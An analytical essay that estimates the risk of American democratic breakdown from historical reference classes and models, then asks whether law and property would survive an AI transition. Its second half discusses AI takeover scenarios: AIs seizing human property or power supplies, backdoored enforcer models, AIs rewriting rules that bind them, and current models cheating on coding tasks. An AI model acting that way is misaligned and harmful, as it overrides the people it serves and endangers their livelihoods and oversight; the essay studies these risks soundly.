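A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which we estimate the chance of a new one. The United States belongs to several:

- Written constitutions have a half-life of about 19 years, which implies a risk of 3.6 percent a year.
- Democracies of all kinds fell 39 times in the 1,611 years that Przeworski and Limongi observed, or 2.4 percent a year.
- Of the 16 European and North American states of 1850, 13 had a break within a century, which implies about 1.7 percent a year.
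- Democracies richer than Argentina in 1975 didn't fall at all in 736 years.

The record combines different kinds of events as well as different kinds of countries. A new constitutional text may harm nobody, while most of the breaks between 1850 and 1950 were revolutions, coups or conquests. Counting only countries more like the United States makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer cases and, if the group is narrowed far enough, no failures to learn from.

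Researchers may also be tempted to draw the boundary after seeing the results. Przeworski and Limongi drew theirs at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so the group above it was bound to have a perfect record. Later events are a better test because the boundary was already set. Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, counted 40 democracies above it, with about 1,300 combined years and one collapse, Thailand's in 2014. He set Venezuela aside as disputed, and the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) would add Hungary. One to three failures in 1,300 years is a rate of 0.08 to 0.23 percent a year.

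Even the age of American democracy depends on how democracy is defined. In Treisman's data it was 218 years old in 2018 by Polity's standard, 98 by V-Dem's, which requires votes for women, and 50 by V-Dem's stricter standard for a liberal democracy. The claim that American democracy has never failed leaves out the southern states' disenfranchisement of Black men in the 1890s, which Lieberman and Mettler (2023), in *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context*, count as a major reversal whose damage lasted 60 years.

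Lieberman and Mettler look for four threats in American history: polarization, conflict over who belongs to the nation, rising inequality and growing presidential power. They find three in each of the 1850s and 1890s, the two periods that ended worst, and all four today. That is a reason for concern, but they compare only six periods in one country, too few to give a probability.

### Treisman's 1 in 3,000

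A statistical model can use every past democracy and adjust for its differences from the country in question. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Treisman used income, economic growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries to estimate the American risk. His estimate was almost 1 in 25 a year at times in the 19th century and less than 1 in 3,000 by 2016.

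Treisman put the risk of democracy failing in Weimar Germany in 1932 at 78 times the 2016 American figure, and in Chile in 1972 at 203 times. He meant this to reassure Americans, but it also implies that the risk of failure within a year was at most 2.6 percent in Germany and 6.8 percent in Chile, just before both democracies fell.

The model could still be right. If 40 countries each face a risk of 2.6 percent, about one of them should fail, and Germany may have been that one. But the model didn't use what people in Germany knew in 1932 about the emergency decrees, the rise of the Nazis and the takeover of Prussia. Its estimate for the United States is likewise an average over countries with similar statistics, regardless of who governs them.

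Treisman's longer study gives estimates of the yearly risk to American democracy that differ by a factor of up to 30,000, depending on what counts as failure. He put the risk at 0.04 percent for falling below Polity's threshold for democracy, 0.07 percent for falling below V-Dem's, and 0.6 percent for losing Freedom House's "free" rating. It was 1 in 5 million on the Lexical Index, which is based mainly on whether elections are competitive.

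The definition of democracy also changes the risk estimates for past years. With V-Dem's data, the estimated risk of American democracy failing reached 1 in 8 a year during the 1930s, because V-Dem counts the country as a democracy only from 1921 and young democracies often failed in the Depression. With Polity's data, the estimate rose only a little, because American democracy was already well over a century old.

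Treisman tested his models on years he hadn't used to fit them. Five countries lost their "free" rating in one test period, and all five were among the 20 he had ranked as most at risk. A simpler model, using only income and state capacity, predicted 22 failures on Polity's measure between 2000 and 2018, which matched the actual number. On V-Dem's measure it predicted 19, but there were 40.

These results are good evidence that he can tell fragile democracies from safe ones. They don't settle whether the safest face a risk of 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 300, because either rate would most likely produce no failures among two dozen countries over a few years.

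The Polity team classed the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020, an event to which Treisman's model gave a probability of about 1 in 2,500. Treisman rejects the classification as inconsistent with Polity's earlier practice and stated criteria. He may well be right, but because such events are so rare, this one disputed classification determines whether the model looks excellent or badly wrong.

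The United States is also far outside the range in which democracies have failed. Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman found no failure above an income of about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years of democracy. American income was $55,000 per person. We can reasonably expect more wealth and experience to help, but without failures at that level we can't estimate how much.

### Przeworski's 1 in 1.8 million

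Przeworski gave the most extreme well-known estimate in an email interview with The Washington Post in September 2020, after President Donald Trump had declined to promise to accept defeat. Concilium Civitas' *Profesor Adam Przeworski w "Washington Post" o prezydencie Trumpie* (2020) reprints the interview in full. Przeworski said that the chance of either side refusing to respect an election falls rapidly as a country has more *alternations*, or peaceful handovers between parties. He put the risk at 1 in 1.8 million elections for the United States, which had had 22 alternations, a world record.

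Przeworski gave the number to show how abnormal the situation was, and went on to say that Trump's refusals had shattered the expectations it was based on. Quoting the number alone makes his view sound complacent.

The figure has varied widely. That November, *"American Exceptionalism" and the 2020 Election* (Przeworski 2020) put it at 1 in 1.6 million. Przeworski's 2021 paper, using a model that included income, put the risk of a constitutional breakdown at around 1 in a billion. An estimate that can change by a factor of 600 depends more on the form of the model than on the evidence.

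Przeworski's data on runs of regular elections between 1820 and 2008 support the underlying idea, because runs with more alternations in power were less likely to break down before the next one. Of 423 runs, 214 broke down before the first alternation. After one alternation, 26 of 156 broke down before a second, and after three, 5 of 72 broke down before a fourth. Only 18 runs had more than six alternations, and none of those broke down.

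The direct evidence about countries with a history like America's consists of 18 cases, none of which broke down. Even if the true breakdown rate were nearly a fifth, there would still be a 1 in 40 chance of seeing no breakdowns in 18 cases. The model's estimate of one in a million therefore depends on fitting a curve to countries with few alternations and extending it to 22 alternations.

An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed effect of each alternation. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 10 percent per election and each alternation multiplies the odds of failure by 0.6. The risk is then 0.5 percent after six alternations and about 1 in 700,000 after 22. If each alternation multiplies the odds by 0.5 instead, the risk is 0.2 percent after six and 1 in 38 million after 22. With so few countries, we could hardly tell a risk of 0.5 percent from one of 0.2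 percent, but the two estimates for 22 alternations differ by a factor of more than fifty.

After Trump lost the 2020 election and refused to concede, a crowd broke into Congress in January 2021 to stop it from confirming the result. Przeworski called the election an anomaly because he could find nothing like it in any rich democracy with a long history of peaceful handovers. The election doesn't strictly contradict his model, because the winner took office and the event to which the model gave odds of 1 in a billion didn't happen.

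Przeworski nevertheless took it as a warning about learning from history. The model might omit something important, such as hostility between parties, that had mattered little under past conditions. Or the old pattern might stop holding past a tipping point, as a climate can stay stable for thousands of years and then shift. He also noted that breakdowns used to happen on identifiable dates, while leaders now weaken elections and courts gradually, so the record may describe a different kind of event. According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), he had already accepted that an outside shock could still bring a coup or a seizure of power after a long peaceful run.

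It is unclear whether the survival of American democracy in 2020 should raise or lower the estimate. Pepinsky (2020), in *Were Political Scientists Too Pessimistic About American Democracy?*, argued that political scientists still had no good way to know how strong the country's institutions were, so they couldn't tell whether their warnings had been excessive. Suppose strong institutions would always survive such a crisis and weak ones would survive it four times in five. Someone who initially thought the institutions were equally likely to be strong or weak should be only 56 percent confident that they are strong after seeing them survive.

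### What 1,076 years without a failure can show

The Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* replied to Przeworski with a much simpler calculation. In a widely used dataset, 25 democracies had lasted more than fifty years. Together they had lasted 1,076 years beyond that point, and none had become a dictatorship.

If the yearly risk of failure is p and each year is independent, the chance of no failures in 1,076 years is (1 − p)^1,076. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, that chance is about 34 percent, so a record with no failures would be unsurprising. At 0.34 percent, it falls to about 2.5 percent, the usual cutoff for the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The record is therefore compatible with any risk from zero to 0.34 percent a year.

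Treisman's 1 in 3,000 is within that range, so it is consistent with the record. But to establish a risk that low from a clean record alone, at the same level of confidence, we would need about 11,000 combined years from old democracies. To establish a risk of 1 in 1.8 million elections, we would need more than six million elections.

A forecaster often wants a single number rather than a range. Under the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century, the chance of a first failure next year, after n years without one, is 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes we start with no idea of the risk, so we treat every value of p, the yearly chance of failure, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n years without a failure is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 such years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first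 gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that n years without a failure are followed by another. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of a failure next year.

The rule gives 1/1,078, or 0.09 percent, for 1,076 years. This figure is rough, because another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, would halve it.

The larger problem is that years aren't independent. One president usually governs for at least four of them, and a recession or war can threaten many countries at once. The blogger therefore treats the 1,076 years as fewer independent observations and estimates a risk between 0.2 and 1 percent a year. Under the rule of succession, that range corresponds to between 100 and 500 independent years of evidence. The blogger admits having no good way to choose the number, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

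Democracies can fail in clusters, as they did when Germany overran six of them in the spring of 1940. None of the six counts against the 1,076 years, because the dataset starts in 1946 and Treisman's limits on age and income leave out foreign occupations. If the main danger to old democracies is a shock that hits many of them together, we should count calendar years instead. The dataset covers 63, and 63 years without such a shock are compatible with one occurring in up to 5.7 percent of years. The true rate is probably much lower, but the number of countries in the data does not lower that upper limit.

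Studying only the cases that lasted also creates a problem of *survivorship*. Democracies that died young never joined the group older than fifty, so we can't use that group's record to estimate a new democracy's chance of lasting. The record can be fair evidence about other old democracies, provided nobody picked the age limit because the failures stopped there. But the blogger chose fifty partly because the risk seemed flat beyond it. Other datasets record failures just past that age, at 52 years for Greece in 1915 and 51 for Venezuela in 2008.

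Mauritius is a more recent candidate. It became independent in 1968 and was among Africa's most enduring democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a borderline autocracy in 2023, after its government had censored the media and wiretapped opponents. Voters changed the government in 2024, and it counted as a democracy again in 2025. Mauritius could be counted as a failure at age 55 or as a narrow escape, depending on how the borderline score is treated.

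### American ratings since 2025

The optimistic estimates all date from before Trump's second term. In 2025 the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. According to V-Dem, this was the country's largest one-year drop since 1789, and only 36 of 25,464 yearly observations worldwide showed a larger one. This comparison makes the drop look somewhat more unusual than it was, because many of those observations are of autocracies whose scores were already too low to fall that far. The likely range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62.

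For the first time in more than fifty years, Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The worst decline was in Congress's ability to check the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem scores elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 figures still rely on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair.

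Other ratings moved the same way. Pew Research Center (2026) compared three sets of ratings and found that all three declined notably in 2025. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one area of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern between July and October 2026.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks academics in their field to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports an average rating of 60 from 568 academics in July, down from 67 in November 2024 but up from 53 in April 2025. They had recently rated Canada at 88 and Mexico at 60. In the group's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), an invented country with partly independent courts and regular but tilted elections scored 44.

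In the July survey, 55 percent of the experts said the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 percent said it had unfair elections with weak checks. On average they gave an 8 percent chance that by 2032 nobody would be able to vote the country's leaders out, or about 1.4 percent a year. At 1 in 3,000 a year, the chance over the same six years would be 0.2 percent.

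Some political scientists dispute these ratings. James Campbell, retired from the University at Buffalo, told NPR that Trump was using legitimate presidential powers to deal with long-standing problems. He added that most of the academics who call Trump autocratic are on the political left and may simply dislike him (*Hundreds of scholars say U.S. is swiftly heading toward authoritarianism*, KIOS, 2025). Right-wing critics sometimes call V-Dem "Soros-funded". KEYT reports that George Soros's foundation is one of V-Dem's many funders, along with the European Commission, the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation.

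The complaint about funding is weak because it doesn't identify any wrong scores. Campbell's point is more serious because these ratings depend on judgement. Treisman, who is not a partisan critic, found that V-Dem's experts rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. Bright Line Watch adjusts its experts' forecasts because their earlier ones were too pessimistic, so 8 percent is probably too high.

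Dislike of Trump can't explain all of it, though. In the July survey of the public, 32 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats said the country had unfair elections and weak checks. The two groups may have had opposite reasons, since only a quarter of Republicans thought elections were free of widespread fraud. Either way, if many people on both sides distrust elections, a losing party has less reason to accept defeat.

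The drop doesn't refute the optimistic models, because the event they describe, the end of American democracy, has not happened. Treisman (2023) still considered that outcome extremely unlikely in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS), Przeworski rejects the idea of a worldwide crisis of democracy, although he regards some recent developments as unprecedented.

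Treisman's model implies that the risk has risen, because it includes a country's current democracy score. He estimates that a fall of 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral index multiplies the risk of breakdown by about 3.6, and the United States fell by that much in 2025. If nothing else changed, his estimate of the risk on V-Dem's measure would rise from 0.07 percent a year to about 0.26 percent. That is still low, but several times the figure people usually quote.

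A democracy that has recovered from a decline may still be at higher risk than it was before. Seema Shah, who leads democracy assessment at the intergovernmental body International IDEA, says that 90 percent of democracies that decline and then recover decline again within five years (WYSO, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*, 2026). Many of those second declines were probably small, but they are another sign that we can't treat each year's risk as independent of earlier years.

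### Ten ordinary years, or a century's change in ten

The table shows the chance of at least one failure in ten years for four of these rates, if the yearly risk stays constant. The last column assumes that risk depends on the amount of social and economic change rather than on the time elapsed, and that a hundred years' worth of change happens in ten. It therefore gives the chance of at least one failure in a hundred ordinary years.

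| Basis for the estimate | Yearly risk | Ten ordinary years | Ten years with a century's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All written constitutions (half-life of 19 years) | 3.6% | 31% | 97% |
| All democracies, about 1950 to 1990 | 2.4% | 22% | 91% |
| Old democracies, near the upper limit | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Treisman's model for the United States | 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The choice of reference class changes the ten-year estimate by a factor of about a hundred. The bottom two rows apply to a rich, old democracy in ordinary times, and the current American ratings are a reason to prefer the higher of the two.

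Nobody has tested the assumption behind the last column. That would require measuring how much each society changed in each decade and comparing that with its rate of breakdown. Some risks depend on how much time passes rather than how much changes. A decade contains only two or three American presidential elections, however fast the economy changes, so it would produce fewer disputed results than a century. But compressed change could be more dangerous than the table suggests, because power might shift too quickly for the losing side to bargain. There were few breakdowns during the industrial growth of 1880 to 1913, but that growth was much slower than a century's change in a decade.

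Taken literally, Treisman's model implies the opposite. He estimates that each extra percentage point of economic growth lowers the risk of breakdown by about 8 percent. If a century of 2 percent annual growth were squeezed into ten years, the economy would grow by about 22 percent a year, and the model would predict a yearly risk roughly four fifths lower. But he estimated that effect mostly from economies growing or shrinking by a few percent, in which governments still depended on people's work and taxes.

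## Whether law and property would hold through the arrival of advanced AI

Every past government has needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments could stop needing them for this during an *AI transition*, the period in which AI systems come to do most economically and militarily important work. Some writers still expect law and property to hold because they think AIs would have their own reasons to uphold them. These writers make a good case that AIs would want some system of property, but a much weaker case that AIs would continue to include people in it.

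### The optimistic argument

The fullest version comes from Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, who proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Any complex economy needs secure property, because people stop working and investing when someone can take the results.
2. There will be many AIs of differing ability, and they will need property rights to deal with one another.
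3. If AIs took everything people own, each AI would have to fear being next.
4. AIs will enter the existing economy gradually, so they will come to depend on the property system people already have.
5. They will therefore uphold that system, including the part that protects people.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner in the country would then stop trusting the law.

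The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in 2009. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. Hanson's optimism depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as with people.

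The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares people in a world with advanced AI to American pensioners. Workers with six-figure incomes give up about a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. Patel hopes governments will tax AIs in the same way and pay everyone a basic income. But workers also keep paying because pensioners can vote and because most workers expect to be old one day. Neither reason would apply to AIs unless people still controlled the government.

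### Trade as a reason for peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to have property rights, but for a different reason. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AIs could gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. They start from a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
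|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 in peace.

A ban on deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose humans then exploit AIs instead of destroying them, which leaves AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. AIs would rather obey than rebel and get 1,000, and humans would rather exploit AIs than leave them alone and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal could work, because humans couldn't give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

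Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains more from 1,667 trades than it could by attacking.

This requires both sides to be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting* (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the two sides could discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 percent.

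Contracts also don't remove the violent outcome. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If all future trade is worth 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to trade too. As in Weingast's game between a ruler and two groups, the same payoffs can lead to peace or robbery, depending on what the players expect of each other.

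Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme fails in the long run unless human work stays valuable to AIs. They think it could, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need only half an hour to do her own tax return, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long.

AIs might hire people for the same reason if they are short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. They could pay people in energy for work that would otherwise tie up chips. But if AIs are short of energy, keeping people alive would use some of the energy they need. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The shortage could easily shift from chips to energy as factories make more chips, so a chip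 shortage is a fragile basis for long-term safety.

Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want human workers. In his version, even if people lived entirely off what they own, AIs would not take it, for fear of damaging everyone's trust in property. His argument could therefore apply for longer, but it relies much more on that fear.

### Whether AIs could protect one another and rob us

Assadi's main evidence that economies need secure property is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt to run Russia almost without it from 1918 to 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also in a civil war, so the policy can't explain all of this, but few economists would doubt that it did great harm.

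The Bolsheviks, however, took property from nearly everyone, while rulers who robbed only one group have often done well. Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290 without destroying other people's confidence in their own property. Japan's land reform left landlords with almost worthless compensation, and the country then had decades of rapid growth.

Assadi discusses a similar case, the removal of the Cherokees under President Andrew Jackson. He argues that breaking treaties with them hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and wars with those tribes got worse. That may be true, but white Americans could still rely on their own deeds and contracts, and the economy grew quickly. Assadi accepts that the British seizure of Tasmania in the 19th century probably benefited the settlers.

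Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that AIs could respect one another's property and take ours without contradiction. In "Won't AIs need the rule of law?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. They add that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trust, and that people couldn't take part in such deals as equals.

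Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. We can be fairly sure that the city's human residents would take over, though we can't predict when.

Assadi replies that AIs probably won't be able to verify one another's intentions easily. Neural networks, the software behind current AIs, are hard to understand even from the inside. An AI that two sides build to enforce a deal might contain a back door. If AIs still have to judge one another by past behaviour, an AI could damage its reputation by robbing people.

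As for the animals, Assadi says we don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them, whereas AIs can talk to us. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far better organized than he is. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a state stronger than either of them, so we can't infer from this example how Amazon would act if it controlled the police.

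Filan asked why an AI that was still useful would feel threatened if AIs got rid of people for no longer being useful. This may be the hardest problem for Assadi's argument. Assadi answered that every AI may become obsolete one day. If weak, medium and strong AIs all have savings, the weak ones can see that better models will replace them, so they have good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob the useless.

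Filan suggested that AIs might avoid this fate by upgrading themselves, or that the strongest might kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi said the weaker AIs could refuse to work or wreck their own hardware. He also thought an economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. These replies are reasonable, but they apply better to the weaker AIs than to people, who would have no work to withhold.

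A simple calculation shows how large a risk of later losing their own property would deter AIs from seizing people's. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and AIs that seize it divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An AI whose property would otherwise be safe gains from the seizure unless the seizure creates a chance greater than h that the AI will later lose everything. That chance has to be above 50 percent to deter the AI if people own half of all wealth, but only above 1 percent if they own 1 percent. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting and economic disruption, which would also discourage seizure.

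People would therefore be safer as a small minority of owners than as owners of nearly everything. Patel argues that people have leverage because they start out with almost all the factories, chips and capital. Owning these assets gives people leverage while AIs are too weak to take them, but it also makes taking them more tempting. The danger is greatest if AIs' power grows much faster than their share of the property.

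There may also be fewer independent AIs than the optimists assume. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that developers will probably build most AI agents on a few underlying models, so the agents' behaviour could be highly correlated. Copies of the same model might pose little threat to one another.

### How gradual the change would be

A single AI far ahead of all others would have no rivals to fear or partners to reassure, and Assadi accepts that it would have no practical reason to respect anyone's property. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips.

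That estimate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 30 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months, and in theory any number of doublings fits into less than three and a half years. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

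Assadi thinks r has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, though he admits that the estimates are extremely noisy. He lowers the odds of an explosion to 5 to 10 percent because past progress also relied on more chips and more human data, which couldn't keep up with such rapid change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. The two forecasts may not describe quite the same event, since Forethought's doesn't specify an explosion driven by software alone.

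Measuring how much AI speeds up research at the leading developers would help test these forecasts, but it wouldn't give us the value of r. Research would speed up in the early stages of an explosion, but also if AI gave researchers a single large boost that didn't build on itself. If a large speed-up were twice as likely when an explosion is coming as when one isn't, finding one should raise Assadi's 5 to 10 percent to roughly 10 to 18 percent.

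Even without an intelligence explosion, the transition could be too quick for the optimists' arguments to hold. Assadi expects people and AIs to work together for a long time, because AIs are far ahead at some tasks and behind at others. Patel imagines thousands of firms gradually mixing human and AI workers. In his view, an AI that went off on its own would lose out to AIs that leased factories and power from people. Both arguments depend on this cooperation lasting long enough for AIs to build up a stake in the system, and faster progress would shorten it.

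AIs could also spend that whole period without owning anything. Salib and Goldstein point out that, under current law, AIs can't make enforceable contracts and their owners can take whatever they earn. They think existing law makes violent conflict more likely. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi are arguing for a major change in the law, so anyone who cites them to show that today's legal order will survive AI is misreading them.

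Companies might have little reason to build AIs that could keep their own wages. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, told Filan that firms could train AIs to hand over the money willingly, or the law could give firms a share of it. Filan replied that if we could train AIs to give us their money, we could train them to do anything else we wanted, and property rights would hardly matter. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs might drift away from the values of the first. That is plausible, but property rights would then have to protect people from AIs that were more powerful and less loyal than the first generation.

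### Whether today's owners would keep their share

AIs could keep a system of property without honouring anyone's present claims. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen disputes the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. He argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as someone with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs lost their gold once the Spanish were strong enough to take it. An AI that stayed within the law could still persuade people to sign everything away.

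Lermen adds that a benevolent AI wouldn't necessarily help shareholders either, because it would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Lermen had tentatively listed among the believers, replied that this was only one of several possibilities. Companies now train their models to follow a written specification that tells them, roughly, to serve users well and obey the law. If that training works and carries over to much more capable systems, the new order could develop from the old one. Rich people and officials would want to keep money valuable, and nobody would have time to organize a revolution.

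Other commenters doubted that the training would carry over, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. They also asked what would stop a chief executive from rewriting the specification in secret. Alexander thought it would be very hard, because the executive would need a team of highly competent accomplices and would have to avoid exposure for months. He noted that OpenAI's previous safety teams had criticized their boss, quit and founded competitors. One commenter replied that a whole company might betray everyone else, even if its leader couldn't betray the company.

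That last objection is the most worrying for ordinary shareholders, because property could survive as an institution while most present owners end up with nothing. The people who control the most powerful AIs might divide the world's wealth among themselves and respect one another's shares.

Owners can also lose a great deal while the law holds, as German bondholders did in the inflation of 1923. *Dos Capital*, another critical essay, points out that heavy taxes on wealth are a mild way of not respecting private property. A state willing to tax AIs would matter more to people who own little than secure property would.

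### When the state no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, a state could stop serving its citizens without a coup or an AI rebellion, through steps that might each be legal and even popular.

Patel says institutions can adapt to great change, since the United States still governs Apple under a constitution from the 1780s. A commenter on his essay, linking to Kulveit's work, replies that the American government and Apple have both always depended on people for their power. The commenter could think of hardly any group that had lost all its economic power and kept its political power. British landowners kept most of their estates after losing their veto, which shows that property can outlast political power. But they lost the veto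 to voters who mostly wanted secure property themselves.

We can go through the conditions that have helped constitutional orders last and ask what would happen to each if rulers no longer needed human soldiers, officials and workers.

| What has helped | What would probably happen to it |
|---|---|
| Clear public rules, so that everyone can see a breach | Persists, if people can still follow the law |
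| Losing parties that expect to win again | Weakens if the winner can use AI to stay in power |
| High income | Uncertain, because rich democracies have relied on taxing people's work |
| Soldiers and police who may refuse orders | Weakens, unless their replacements can refuse too |
| Strikes and protests | Strikes lose their force, and protests depend on how the police respond |
| Governments that live on their citizens' taxes | Reverses, as people become a cost instead of a source of revenue |
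| Few military coups | Uncertain, because fewer officers could plot a coup but a coup would need fewer people |

Most of the conditions that advanced AI would weaken are ones that let people resist a ruler already in office. In South Korea in 2024, soldiers were slow to use force against lawmakers, so the lawmakers had time to vote down martial law. Machines that obeyed the president instantly would have cleared the building. Oil states are the closest existing parallel to governments that don't need their citizens' taxes. Treisman's evidence that oil income endangers democracy was suggestive but mixed.

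Governments could instead use machines that refuse illegal orders. Kolt discusses designing AIs that treat obeying the law as a duty, whether or not anyone would punish them for breaking it. He says this would be difficult because AIs tend to find loopholes in whatever developers measure. If this worked, the machines could protect people better than human soldiers do, since their refusal wouldn't depend on career concerns or on what their colleagues would do.

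Staffing a government with AI would also mean relying heavily on a few models. Human officials each decide whether to obey, so a ruler has to win over many of them. If every official and police officer ran on the same model, they would probably all refuse an order or all carry it out. Someone who secretly altered that model would control the entire state.

Kolt describes three further dangers. AIs that help write the law could loosen the rules that apply to themselves. Laws might also change so quickly that people no longer know what they are, which would damage the focal points people rely on to resist together. Finally, AIs could catch every minor offence, which would make it nearly impossible to break an unjust law in protest.

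In the shifting-power model, the weaker side gets good terms only while it can still fight. If the model applies to advanced AI, people should try to secure a bargain early, but they would need a way to make the stronger side keep it later.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

AI itself might be able to enforce such a bargain. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AIs as capable as people could run an institution that kept the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they say little about how likely this is. They explain how AI could remove several causes that have ended governments in the past.

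| Past cause of change | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed the course of Soviet and Chinese communism | AIs don't age, and spare copies would survive accidents |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions would eventually run out, or would matter little to a government with overwhelming power |
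| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or fail to stop one | Loyal machines would replace the soldiers |

Ageing may matter less than the other factors. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators did not age.

Forethought proposes that an institution store its goals in complete AI minds, which could answer questions that a written text leaves open. It compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as final. If the working AIs changed over time, the institution could restart an original copy to check them.

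Keeping the copies accurate would be fairly easy. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. As long as most copies are intact, the institution could repair the damaged ones and start again. This would not fix a flaw in the original, which every copy would share.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the AIs would keep their goals as they learned. People's values seem mixed up with everything else they know, and the same may be true of AIs. An institution could limit the risk by resetting its AIs often or, in the extreme case, by halting new ideas altogether. Someone would also have to work out how to give AIs the right goals in the first place. If nobody does, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AIs with goals of their own could end up in charge permanently.

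The institution would also need overwhelming economic and military power. Two rival institutions with different goals might fight until one destroyed the other. Forethought suggests that rivals could coexist indefinitely if defending territory were much easier than attacking it, as it might be between distant stars.

People wouldn't have to decide all of this at once. A government might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to extend its life further. Finnveden and colleagues think many leaders would want to do this, because AIs that think much faster than people could cause so many wars and shifts of power that, without a far more stable system, human leaders might not survive a normal lifetime.

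Lasting institutions could be very good for people who would otherwise lose their leverage, because they could protect basic rights after people could no longer defend themselves. Finnveden and colleagues also describe an institution that only a democratic vote could change, which would keep elections going without deciding their results in advance.

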